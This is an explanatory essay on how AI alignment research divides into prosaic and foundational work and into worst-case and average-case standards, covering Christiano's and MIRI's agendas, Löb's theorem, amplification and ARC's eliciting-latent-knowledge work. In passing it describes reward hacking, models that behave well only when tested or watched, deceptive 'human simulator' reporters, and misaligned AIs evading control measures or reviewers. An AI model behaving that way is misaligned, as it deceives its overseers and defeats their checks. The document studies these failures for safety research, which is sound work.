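# Prosaic versus foundational, worst-case versus average-case: two dividing lines in AI alignment research

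## What the two distinctions mean

AI alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. People in the field often classify one another by the kind of AI they study and by how much safety they demand. *Prosaic* research concerns systems like today's, while *foundational* research concerns agents and minds in general. Researchers with a *worst-case* standard want a method that does not fail even under the least favourable conditions, while those with an *average-case* standard accept one that works well in typical conditions.

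Understanding both distinctions requires some knowledge of how developers make current models. A large language model begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights until it predicts the next word fragment well. The result is a base model, which continues text in the manner of its training data and has no particular tendency to be helpful until post-training. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer. Those predictions then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning (RL), which means training by rewarding outcomes instead of by imitating examples. Developers also use RL on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and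 programming. This is largely how they produce reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. A characteristic fault of RL is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal without doing what the developer meant the signal to measure. No one writes the finished model's behaviour down as rules, so developers find out what a model does mostly by testing it.

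### Prosaic and foundational research

Prosaic alignment research assumes that developers will build powerful AI by scaling up today's kinds of methods, without new ideas about how intelligence works. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, used the word in this sense in 2016, when he argued that the field should prioritise this possibility. Researchers can do prosaic work on systems far more capable than any person, so long as they expect scaled-up training to produce those systems. The work can also be theoretical, such as analysing a training procedure for neural networks with pen and paper.

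Foundational research asks what agency, goals, concepts and trust are in general, whatever the architecture. The best-known programme of this kind is agent foundations, which began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its topics include:

- decision theory, the study of what it is rational for an agent to do;
- self-reference, or how a system can reason about itself and its successors;
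- logical uncertainty, or how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted;
- corrigibility, the property of an agent that lets its operators correct it or shut it down.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field's projects, describes agent foundations as aiming for philosophical clarity and formal definitions for building blocks that might help align a strong superintelligence.

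Prosaic and foundational work differ in what would make them obsolete. If a new kind of hardware or design replaced today's neural networks, tools for reading or steering the internals of those networks might stop working. The same review lists a small programme that starts from this worry. A theorem about when any agent can trust its successor would still hold. Foundational work is more durable because it is further from particular systems, but for the same reason a theorem about ideal agents may not settle whether a given language model counts as an agent at all.

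### What counts as success

A method meets an average-case standard if the system behaves well on typical inputs or in typical training runs. It meets a worst-case standard only if no input, or no training outcome consistent with the evidence, makes it fail. The pessimistic case falls between the two, and requires the method to work in conditions worse than expected, but not in every conceivable one. *Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024) uses these three terms as the columns of a more detailed table of research types. Ngo writes that most machine-learning research tries to improve average performance, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to prevent misbehaviour that may be very rare and may occur mostly when a model predicts it won't be detected. He compares this to cybersecurity, where all software engineers could in principle build security into their products, but in practice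 secure systems take different skills and rarely get built unless a team makes them its main priority.

An invented example makes the gap between the standards concrete. A chat model answers 10 million prompts a day, and one prompt in a million makes it do something seriously harmful. Its success rate is 99.9999 per cent, which is close to perfect by any average. The expected number of failures per day is 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10, and the probability of at least one failure on a given day is

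1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷) ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.99995.

A developer who tests the model on 1,000 ordinary prompts has about one chance in a thousand of seeing the problem, and would need roughly three million prompts for a 95 per cent chance. But an opponent who learns one of the failing prompts can make the model fail every time.

If anything, the example understates the gap between testing and deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts typical test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions of queries that deployed models receive each day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) considers a failure triggered by one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred.

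"One in a million" can also describe two different models. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a safe answer on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Jones and colleagues therefore give every query an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Suppose that in one version of the chat model, one prompt in each million has an elicitation probability of 1 and all the others have 0, while in a second version every prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million. Both versions fail about ten times a day and have the same *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one answer among all those given shows the behaviour. But the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among the prompts that users send, is almost certainly 1 for the first version on any given day and only 0.000001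 for the second. An opponent can break the first version at will, but must ask the second about a million times because no prompt works better than any other. When Jones and colleagues measured real models, they found many queries with small but non-zero probabilities, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) that the models refused on most attempts.

In a review posted under Ngo's essay, one reader objects that nobody has made clear which distribution of situations the "average case" refers to, and adds that rare failures can have systematic causes rather than being bad luck. The reviewer prefers to distinguish fragile methods from robust ones. Fragile methods suit people who can tolerate failures and repair the system after each one until they are satisfied, while people who cannot tolerate even one failure need robust methods. On this account, ten failures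 a day may be tolerable or disastrous depending on the harm. A developer can patch a model that is occasionally rude, but cannot take back weapon instructions that the model has already given out.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

The chat model illustrates the worst case *over inputs*, where the question is whether any prompt makes a given model fail. How much such a failure matters depends on how the prompts arrive. The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates situations in which something optimizes against the developer from situations in which failure is a random draw. When the draw is random, what matters is how often the model fails. An opponent will search for the prompts that cause failure, so even a tiny share of them is a problem. The opponent may be a user, or it may be the model itself, if training has given it goals that its developer did not intend and it acts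 on them only when it has a good opportunity.

Researchers also speak of the worst case *over assumptions*, where the uncertainty is about which model the developer has. Suppose a model passes a test of a million prompts. It may have no failing prompt, it may fail on one prompt in ten million, or it may behave well only in situations that resemble tests. A researcher who takes the worst case over assumptions wants a method that would work even if training had produced the last kind of model. The *Shallow review* describes work on AI control in these terms. Control researchers assume that early powerful systems are misaligned and actively trying to get around safety measures, and they look for protocols that would still get useful work out of such systems while preventing sabotage.

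These two senses need different justifications, and *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns against confusing them. A misaligned model may work against its developer, but the training procedure does not. If half of the models that training could produce were aligned, the developer would have an even chance of getting one, and a bad model that training rarely produced would pose a correspondingly small risk. So people who assume the worst about training need another reason, such as wanting a solution that works in general, much as cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message.

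The phrase can also refer to the worst case over *outcomes*. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses it for technical work on preventing futures that contain vast amounts of suffering. An AI under human control could also bring about such futures. This use reflects a view about which futures matter most to avoid, and is separate from the distinction between worst-case and average-case methods.

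### Crossing the two lines

Prosaic and foundational research differ in which systems the researcher assumes, while worst-case and average-case standards differ in what the researcher will accept as success. An answer to one question does not settle the other, and each of the four combinations has at least one plausible research programme, meaning a line of work that states a problem and a way to reduce risk.

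Iterative alignment is the ordinary work of post-training teams, who nudge a base model towards better outputs. It is prosaic and average-case, since success mostly means good behaviour on the kinds of input the teams collect. The *Shallow review* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people do this work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, also works on trained neural networks, but it is concerned with the worst case. According to one of its researchers, it hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from the network's internal structure, without having to observe such a failure, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Agent foundations is foundational and worst-case. Natural abstractions, a programme that seeks a theory of how concepts form and when one system's concepts translate into another's,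 is an example of foundational work that leans towards the average case.

| | Average-case standard | Worst-case standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosaic** | Iterative alignment | ARC's estimation of rare catastrophic behaviour |
| **Foundational** | Natural abstractions | Agent foundations |

Some of these placements are doubtful. Natural abstractions is the least certain. It belongs on the left only if its central idea is a claim about what most learning systems do, and people in the programme who have superintelligence in mind may reject that reading. ARC's goal belongs on the right, but its working results so far are average-case. Its best algorithm estimates the mean output of a simple network with less computation than sampling needs. The error is small on average over random settings of the weights, but a trained network's weights are not random. This average is over networks, not prompts,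 so the meaning of "average-case" depends on what is being averaged over.

Even agent foundations does not fit neatly into one category. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, the previous year's edition of the survey, listed "worst-case" as the target of a small agent-foundations project led by Alex Altair. Altair replied that the work was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case", and that it was meant more to understand the nature of the problems than to solve them.

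### Beliefs or membership

Two hypotheses could explain why researchers end up on one side of a line or the other. According to the belief hypothesis, the labels follow real disagreements about timelines and difficulty. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will be able to do most human intellectual work. Difficulty is how unlikely the person thinks alignment is to succeed with ordinary effort, often expressed as P(doom), the probability of catastrophe from AI. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years has reason to study existing systems, and someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy has reason to be content with methods that work on average. According to the membership hypothesis, the labels mostly mark which camp a person belongs to, meaning a group of researchers known by one of the labels, whatever they believe, and people acquire a label from their colleagues, their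 employer and the forums they read.

Some evidence appears to support the belief hypothesis. Ngo observes that the harder people think alignment is, the more likely they are to regard most existing research as useless or harmful, and he gives MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as an example. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the website that accompanies the 2025 survey, labels one prosaic training technique "average case" and lists beliefs that would justify it, including that current language models do not seem very dangerous, that progress is generally smooth and that alignment is easier than the relevant capabilities. But the list reflects the reviewers' judgment, and they spent only about two hours on each entry, so it does not establish what the people who use the technique think.

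*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* reports that many prominent alignment researchers put P(doom) well below 50 per cent but still concentrate on scenarios worse than they expect, because they think their work makes the most difference there. This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, since researchers can hold their work to a demanding standard while being fairly hopeful about the outcome.

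If the two distinctions reflect researchers' beliefs, a researcher's timeline and P(doom) should predict their label, and researchers should change programmes when their forecasts change. If the distinctions reflect group membership, people with the same forecasts should turn up in different camps, and researchers should keep their labels after their forecasts change. People also pick up forecasts from their colleagues, so a correlation between labels and forecasts would not settle the question, and what researchers do after the evidence shifts is a better test.

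## Christiano's prosaic proposal and MIRI's agent foundations

The line between prosaic and foundational research goes back to two texts. In December 2014 MIRI published a research agenda that put theory before practice, and in November 2016 Christiano made his case for prosaic research. Christiano knew MIRI's programme at first hand, because he had written one of its technical reports, on assigning probabilities to logical statements, and had worked with Yudkowsky on programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then researched alignment at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team, before moving to ARC.

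### Christiano's argument

Christiano supposes that developers build prosaic artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can replicate human behaviour and uses only known kinds of methods. He argues that on the day it existed, people would know about as much about aligning it as they did in 2016. Developers would have learned which architecture worked, and having a real system to experiment on might make alignment researchers several times more efficient. But by assumption the system would embody no new insight into intelligence, so its arrival would not supply the idea missing from alignment research. In 2016 developers could already write reinforcement learning code that might reach superhuman skill with enough computing power and a lot of adjustment, but nobody could write code for any of the alignment proposals.

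The danger Christiano describes comes from the reward signal, which has to be something a computer can calculate. He imagines a company that runs itself and is trained by RL to maximise profit. Its shareholders benefit while they control the hardware and the reward and while the law can restrain the company. Once such companies become much more powerful than their owners and the police, both restraints fail. Developers could agree to hold their systems back, but anyone who cheated would gain an economic advantage.

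Much of the argument is meant for people who doubt that prosaic AGI will ever exist. Christiano needs only a modest probability that it will, and he puts it above 10 per cent. He also guesses that an hour of alignment research is worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later, because research has diminishing returns and an early arrival leaves less time for it. If a researcher gives early arrival a probability of only 20 per cent, its weight is 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival, so about 70 per cent of the value of the researcher's work lies in the early cases. Those are also the cases in which developers are most likely to have used known methods. The conclusion depends heavily on the factor of ten, since with a factor of two the early cases would hold only a third of the value.

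Christiano argues that alignment research can be useful even before the design of AGI is known, in response to doubts that anyone can align a system whose design is unknown. If the right approach depends entirely on the architecture, and the most likely architecture has a probability of 25 per cent, a researcher who works on that one has a one-in-four chance of doing useful work. Knowing the architecture in advance would therefore make the research at most four times as effective. Even if AGI does require a new idea, it will probably also use many existing techniques, and whatever makes those techniques hard to align will still be a problem.

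Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that nobody could be confident of this, since the claim covers every method that anyone might invent. If it was true, he wanted strong evidence as early as possible. He argued that the world would then have to rely on developers coordinating to avoid catastrophe, and that AI researchers would not change course without such evidence.

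A researcher could accept this argument and still think prosaic AGI unlikely, so choosing prosaic research in 2016 was only weak evidence that a person expected scaling to work.

### MIRI's case for theory

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, set out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying good goals formally, and ensuring that the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. They doubt that testing can meet these challenges. As an example, they describe researchers who used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation that contained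 only the features that seemed relevant.

Soares and Fallenstein therefore want a formal understanding of what problem a system is meant to solve and why that particular system can be expected to solve it. The second question has to wait until the system exists, but theorists can start on the first at any time. They use chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the full tree, but a programmer who knows what a shortcut approximates has grounds for trusting it. Soares and Fallenstein want to give general intelligence a foundation of this kind.

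They decided against leaving the theory to ordinary AI research, because poorly understood techniques might produce superintelligence first. They were willing to delegate many other problems to AI systems, but thought it unsafe to ask a system that has reasons to deceive its programmers to work out how to remove those reasons. In safety-critical work, they wrote, "it is crucial that the theory come first". A later edition, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, makes the weaker claim that "certain theoretical insights" must come first. MIRI changed the title in 2016 to distinguish this agenda from another that it would pursue in parallel, according to a note added to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

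In the forum thread *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader of the agenda doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The reader thought that safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Christiano and MIRI agreed that useful work could begin before powerful systems arrived.

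### An agent that wants to trust its successor

Soares and Fallenstein call one of their problems Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of agents smarter than themselves. People may build a moderately intelligent system that then builds a smarter one. The outcome then depends on how well the first system reasons about its successor. The first system cannot check every action the successor would take, because if it could predict them all, the successor would not be smarter. It therefore has to reason about the successor in general terms.

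Take a parent that acts only when it has proved the action safe, using a formal theory T, for instance the standard axioms of arithmetic. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. The natural reasoning goes as follows:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. The parent can check this by reading the successor's code.
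2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe.

The second step fails. The parent needs to prove □φ → φ in T for every possible action, where φ is the statement that the action is safe and □φ means "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The parent can therefore trust a proof that an action is safe only if it can already prove the same thing itself. If T supported the second step for every action, it would prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones. If T proved □φ → φ with "0 = 1" as φ, it would also prove 0 = 1.

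The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ, or "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then:

1. If T proves L, it also proves □L, because it can check its own proofs.
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L → φ, because the two are equivalent. With □L from the previous step, this gives φ.
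3. T can carry out the reasoning in these two steps itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
4. Combining this with the assumption □φ → φ, T proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
6. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

A parent with a stronger theory can trust a successor with a weaker one. If the parent has all the axioms of T and also assumes that whatever T proves is true, it can accept a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can accept only something weaker still, so the chain of trusted successors eventually ends. According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an agent can trust only a reasoner strictly weaker than itself, which is also a problem for anyone who hopes to prove that an AI system reasons correctly.

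Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who described the obstacle in 2013, found technical ways around it. One adds an unknown number k to the theory. The parent may trust the successor's proofs as long as k is above zero, and a proof that covers k steps for the successor covers k − 1 for the parent. Seen from outside the theory, k can be arbitrarily large, so the chain of successors can be arbitrarily long. But it is unclear what such a number would mean to the agent, or what believing in it would involve.

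Soares and Fallenstein anticipated the objection that real agents will reason with probabilities, and answered that many of the obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on a more hopeful observation by Stuart Armstrong, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch theorems about agents that maximise expected utility, the value of outcomes weighted by their probability. In the simplest case, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once, and its reward depends only on its outward behaviour. Any plan in which the agent rewrites itself then earns the same reward as another plan that produces the same behaviour without rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to change itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that decides everything at once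 never has to trust a later decision. Their version with separate decisions has to assume that those decisions are already well coordinated, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". They say such theorems are a long way from giving significant practical advice.

The Löb problem is foundational in subject, but part of its difficulty comes from a worst-case standard, which requires the parent agent to prove that no action of its successor will be unsafe. An agent that accepts a high probability of safety avoids the theorem's obstacle, though it still needs a reason to believe its own estimates. Soares and Fallenstein argued for the strict standard because people already use formal methods for software such as autopilots, and an error in a self-improving system could affect everything it later builds. One defender of this research said that a convincing case that a simulated human brain could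 safely modify itself many times using ordinary human reasoning would count against it.

### MIRI's second agenda

MIRI had begun to work on the prosaic side of the line nearly four months before Christiano's essay. In *New paper* (2016), published in July, it announced an agenda on machine learning and said it would split its time about equally between this and the 2014 agenda. Taylor et al. (2016), whose co-authors include Yudkowsky, describe eight research areas, some about specifying what a system should value and others about tolerating errors. They write that any solution must also work for systems much more capable than existing ones, and they reject methods that work only because a system has not discovered some fact or thought of some strategy. MIRI noted a fair bit of overlap with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda that machine-learning researchers from Google and elsewhere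 had published that summer.

An even split makes sense if MIRI's researchers were unsure which kind of AI was coming, and it is hard to explain as loyalty to a camp. But it was an announced plan, and does not show how MIRI's staff spent the following years. MIRI later changed course altogether.

### What the two sides disagreed about

A summary from the time described the dispute as a choice between aligning "messy" AI, found by a search procedure such as gradient descent, and developing "principled" AI based on theories like those of probability. Both sides thought that present methods might scale, although this summary suggests that they disagreed about it. Christiano pointed out that over thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of how to think. Soares and Fallenstein also thought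 that poorly understood techniques might produce superintelligence, but they feared that nobody would be able to align it.

Timelines did not clearly separate the two sides either. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced a paper on Vingean reflection, placed human-level AI "in the domain of futurism". Soares and Fallenstein argued that their theory would help whether powerful systems came in ten years or a hundred. Christiano thought there was a significant chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years if known methods were enough. Both sides concluded that work should begin at once, although a short timeline is more of a problem for people who want the theory finished first.

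They disagreed more about how abruptly AI would improve. Christiano hoped to use each aligned system to help align a slightly stronger one, which works only if the steps are small. Yudkowsky has argued that failure on the first really dangerous attempt would be fatal, and that progress can be very fast. He cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. In 2021 he and Richard Ngo debated the difficulty of alignment on Discord, with Soares as moderator. The published transcripts (Ngo and Yudkowsky 2021) grew into a series that included Christiano and several others. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued largely about takeoff, or how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected a rapid but continuous rise that would show up in the economy first, while Yudkowsky expected much less warning.

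Christiano and MIRI also defined success differently. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks MIRI defines it as a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. He would be satisfied if humans left the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. He also expects several chances to recover after something goes wrong. Their different standards make estimates of difficulty hard to compare, because someone who requires a guarantee will judge alignment to be harder than someone who does not, even if they agree on every technical fact.

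### The argument over amplification

The most detailed exchange concerned a specific proposal of Christiano's, iterated amplification and distillation. It starts with a person, H, and a simple AI agent, A₀. In the amplification step, H works with many copies of the agent as assistants, and together they can do more than H could do alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new and faster agent to reproduce what the whole group does. They then repeat the process with the new agent:

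Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

If every step preserves alignment, the agents can become very capable while remaining aligned. In 2018 Yudkowsky published a long criticism of the proposal, with Christiano's replies included. He warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal.

Yudkowsky first objected to the amplification step. He argued that good people can each follow a few rules in a vast computation without understanding what it does, in which case their goodness has no effect on the result. He asked how agents who each live for one day, long enough to learn algebra, could together invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus. If no agent understands the method, none can tell whether the group is using it for good or ill.

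Christiano answered that he did not assume aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He agreed that the scheme fails if the group can become more capable only through such optimisation. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far people can break intellectual work into small pieces, and proposed finding and running simple tests on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

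Yudkowsky raised a different problem with the distillation step. He granted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, which would avoid the usual dangers of RL. But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one whose games a scholar could not tell from that player's. An AI able to imitate people exactly would therefore already be extremely powerful, and developers would need some other way to make it safe. A looser imitation would not be guaranteed to be as trustworthy as the person. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves Rubik's cubes and also secretly makes the computer's memory transmit mobile-phone signals. Developers can easily test that it solves the cube, but they have no simple test that it does nothing else.

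Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said he was not relying on it. He proposed two other safeguards. The first, which he called informed oversight, was to have a smarter agent with access to the weaker agent's internal reasoning look for harmful side effects. The second was to use techniques for finding the situations in which an agent would behave worst, or for showing that it would never behave badly. If Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he wrote, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed".

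Informed oversight was also one of the eight areas in MIRI's machine-learning agenda, so the two sides shared a research problem despite their dispute. Christiano's proposal assumed ordinary machine learning but depended on worst-case reliability, which he later made central to ARC's work. In this exchange the two men disagreed about whether a procedure would work, and Christiano identified findings that would change his mind. That fits the belief hypothesis better than the membership hypothesis.

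### What "prosaic" came to mean

Other people had begun to use "prosaic" in a different sense. In a 2021 forum exchange, one commenter argued that if superintelligence turned out to be roughly a much larger GPT model with reinforcement learning added, it was very important to understand models on the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The commenter added that if superintelligence never happened, prosaic alignment would be "the only kind of alignment". Another reader objected that this did not follow from the original definition. The reader wrote that Christiano's whole programme was about aligning superintelligence and that "'Prosaic' was never meant to imply 'dumb'", because Christiano expected current techniques to scale to very high levels of capability.

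The first commenter replied that the term could cover weaker systems too, since techniques that aligned the larger model would probably work on the smaller one. Christiano's argument depends on the opposite inference, from current systems to much stronger ones. A researcher who uses "prosaic" only to mean work on current models need not have a view on whether that inference is sound.

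## The Alignment Research Center: today's models, worst-case standard

In his 2018 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano put his hopes in two tools that did not yet exist. One would search a model's internal reasoning for harmful side effects, and the other would show that a model never behaves badly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on versions of both since 2021. ARC expects modern machine-learning techniques to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough, so its research is prosaic in Christiano's original sense. Its early method was also strictly worst-case, because ARC rejected a training strategy as soon as someone described a possible model on which it would fail.

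### The vault and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. Its sensors and machinery are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI runs them. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor and chooses one whose predicted video a person would like.

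Some sequences produce a good video without protecting the diamond. One might replace it with a fake, or let a thief tamper with the camera. Extra cameras help only until the AI finds a sequence that makes the diamond look safe on all of them. But the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it could not predict what the camera shows afterwards. Christiano and colleagues want to train an additional part, the reporter, that has access to this computation and truthfully answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They call the problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

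### Two rounds of the game

ARC's researchers test ideas on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a way the predictor might work, and then a bad reporter that would do as well in training as an honest one. The breaker has to show only that this case is plausible, not that it is likely. But the reporter must give a plainly wrong answer to a simple question, and the predictor must know the correct answer.

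The builder's first idea is to train the reporter on easy cases. In these, a weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything it does and label each video with the right answer. The builder hopes the reporter will learn to answer honestly and keep doing so when a stronger AI is in charge.

In reply, the breaker supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. This is a web of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, so that evidence about some variables changes the probabilities of the others. The people who label the videos also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

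- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own conclusions into human terms. It looks through the points in space, finds the diamond and reports where it is.
- The *human simulator* ignores those conclusions. It takes the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

People are always right about the easy cases, so the two reporters give identical answers in training and the data favours neither. When a strong AI swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the labels contain human mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

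In the second round, the builder has a human operator try to fool other people, and trains the reporter on what the operator knows. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives wrong answers in training, while the direct translator gives right ones.

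The breaker responds with a reporter that still uses human concepts but applies them more thoroughly than any observer. It checks all hundred flaws, detects number 9 and answers every training question correctly. It fails only when a much smarter AI uses an attack that no human concept covers, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look innocent.

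The builder can extend human concepts by giving people AI assistants that do science. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, may discover things that science could reach only with far more computation. This defeats the strategy, because Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only a little more computation than ordinary training.

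They also consider penalising the reporter for complexity. This might favour a direct translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But as developers make the predictor larger, the dictionary may keep growing while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty could eventually favour the human simulator.

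None of the strategies in the report met the worst-case standard. Christiano still gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. ARC later offered prizes for outside proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, one group of entrants suggested recognising the human simulator by its similarity to another model that predicts human behaviour.

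Christiano and colleagues answer the objection that no real network reasons with a tidy Bayes net. They say that real networks will probably use something like it for part of their reasoning, and they see no evident reason why an honest reporter would fail in the simple case and succeed in the messy one. They also think that a method that works on human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, leaving no time to invent another. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models", and accepts this because the approach lets it consider many ideas quickly.

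Other researchers study ELK by experiment. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to look for the right answer. Probes on the middle layers usually found it, even when the model's output was wrong. This would not satisfy the breaker, who can describe a model on which the probe fails, but it is evidence about how real networks store knowledge. ELK is therefore worst-case only because ARC chose that standard, and others can work on it with an average-case one.

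### Five replies to "that is far-fetched"

ARC's counterexamples can sound contrived. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, gives several reasons for assuming the worst. The right reply to someone who finds a scenario far-fetched depends on which reason applies.

| Reason to assume the worst | Example | Reply to "that is far-fetched" |
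|---|---|---|
| An opponent is optimising against you | A misaligned AI looks for a harmful plan that ten human reviewers will miss | The plan is unusual, but a powerful search favours plans like it. Show that there is no opponent, or that the opponent could not find such a plan. |
| Most candidates are bad | Training could produce more deceptive models than aligned ones | It is not far-fetched. We should argue about the real proportions. |
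| Generality | Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message | It may be unlikely, but a solution to the hard case also works in easier ones, and nobody has shown that the hard case is impossible. |
| Effort goes where it matters most | Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely studies worse scenarios than they expect | It is worse than I expect, but my work can make the most difference there. |
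| Many small risks | A terrorist joins the team that labels the training data | It probably won't happen, but there may be a hundred other dangers like it, and they are worth removing. |

A reviewer of the essay complained that it only lists things to say in an argument, but the replies differ in what evidence would refute them. If experiments showed that training almost always produces honest models, the claim that most candidates are bad would be false, but the case for a general solution would still hold. The alignment researcher Mary Phuong suggests separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to work on the cases where they do.

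Two of these reasons apply to the SmartVault. One is optimisation against the owner. The search procedure picks plans that look good to people, so if some plans fool people, it will tend to find them, whether or not anything in the system aims to deceive. The choice between the two reporters is different, because gradient descent does not search for a human simulator, and it is unknown how often it would produce one. Here ARC relies on generality. If the predictor might reason with a Bayes net, the strategy has to work for that predictor, "regardless of how likely" the case is. Evidence that gradient descent usually finds the direct translator would make ARC's problem less urgent but would not solve it.

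### What a clean test can show

By 2025 ARC had moved on from inventing counterexamples. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ELK as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. ARC now looks for heuristic explanations, which account for a network's behaviour by analysing its weights and produce a numerical estimate. They are not proofs, because they may assume, for example, that two quantities are independent when nobody knows of a connection between them.

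The link with ELK is clearest in the vault example. Normally the video shows a diamond because there is one in the room, but after tampering it shows one for some other reason. If the owner had an explanation of the normal cases, a computer might be able to flag a video that shows a diamond for a different reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

Explanations could also help with rare failures, which random testing cannot easily rule out. Suppose a developer tests a model on n random prompts and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5 per cent when pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million clean tests, the rate could still be about three in a million, which would mean 30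 failures a day in a service that answers ten million prompts a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a trillion would take about three trillion clean tests.

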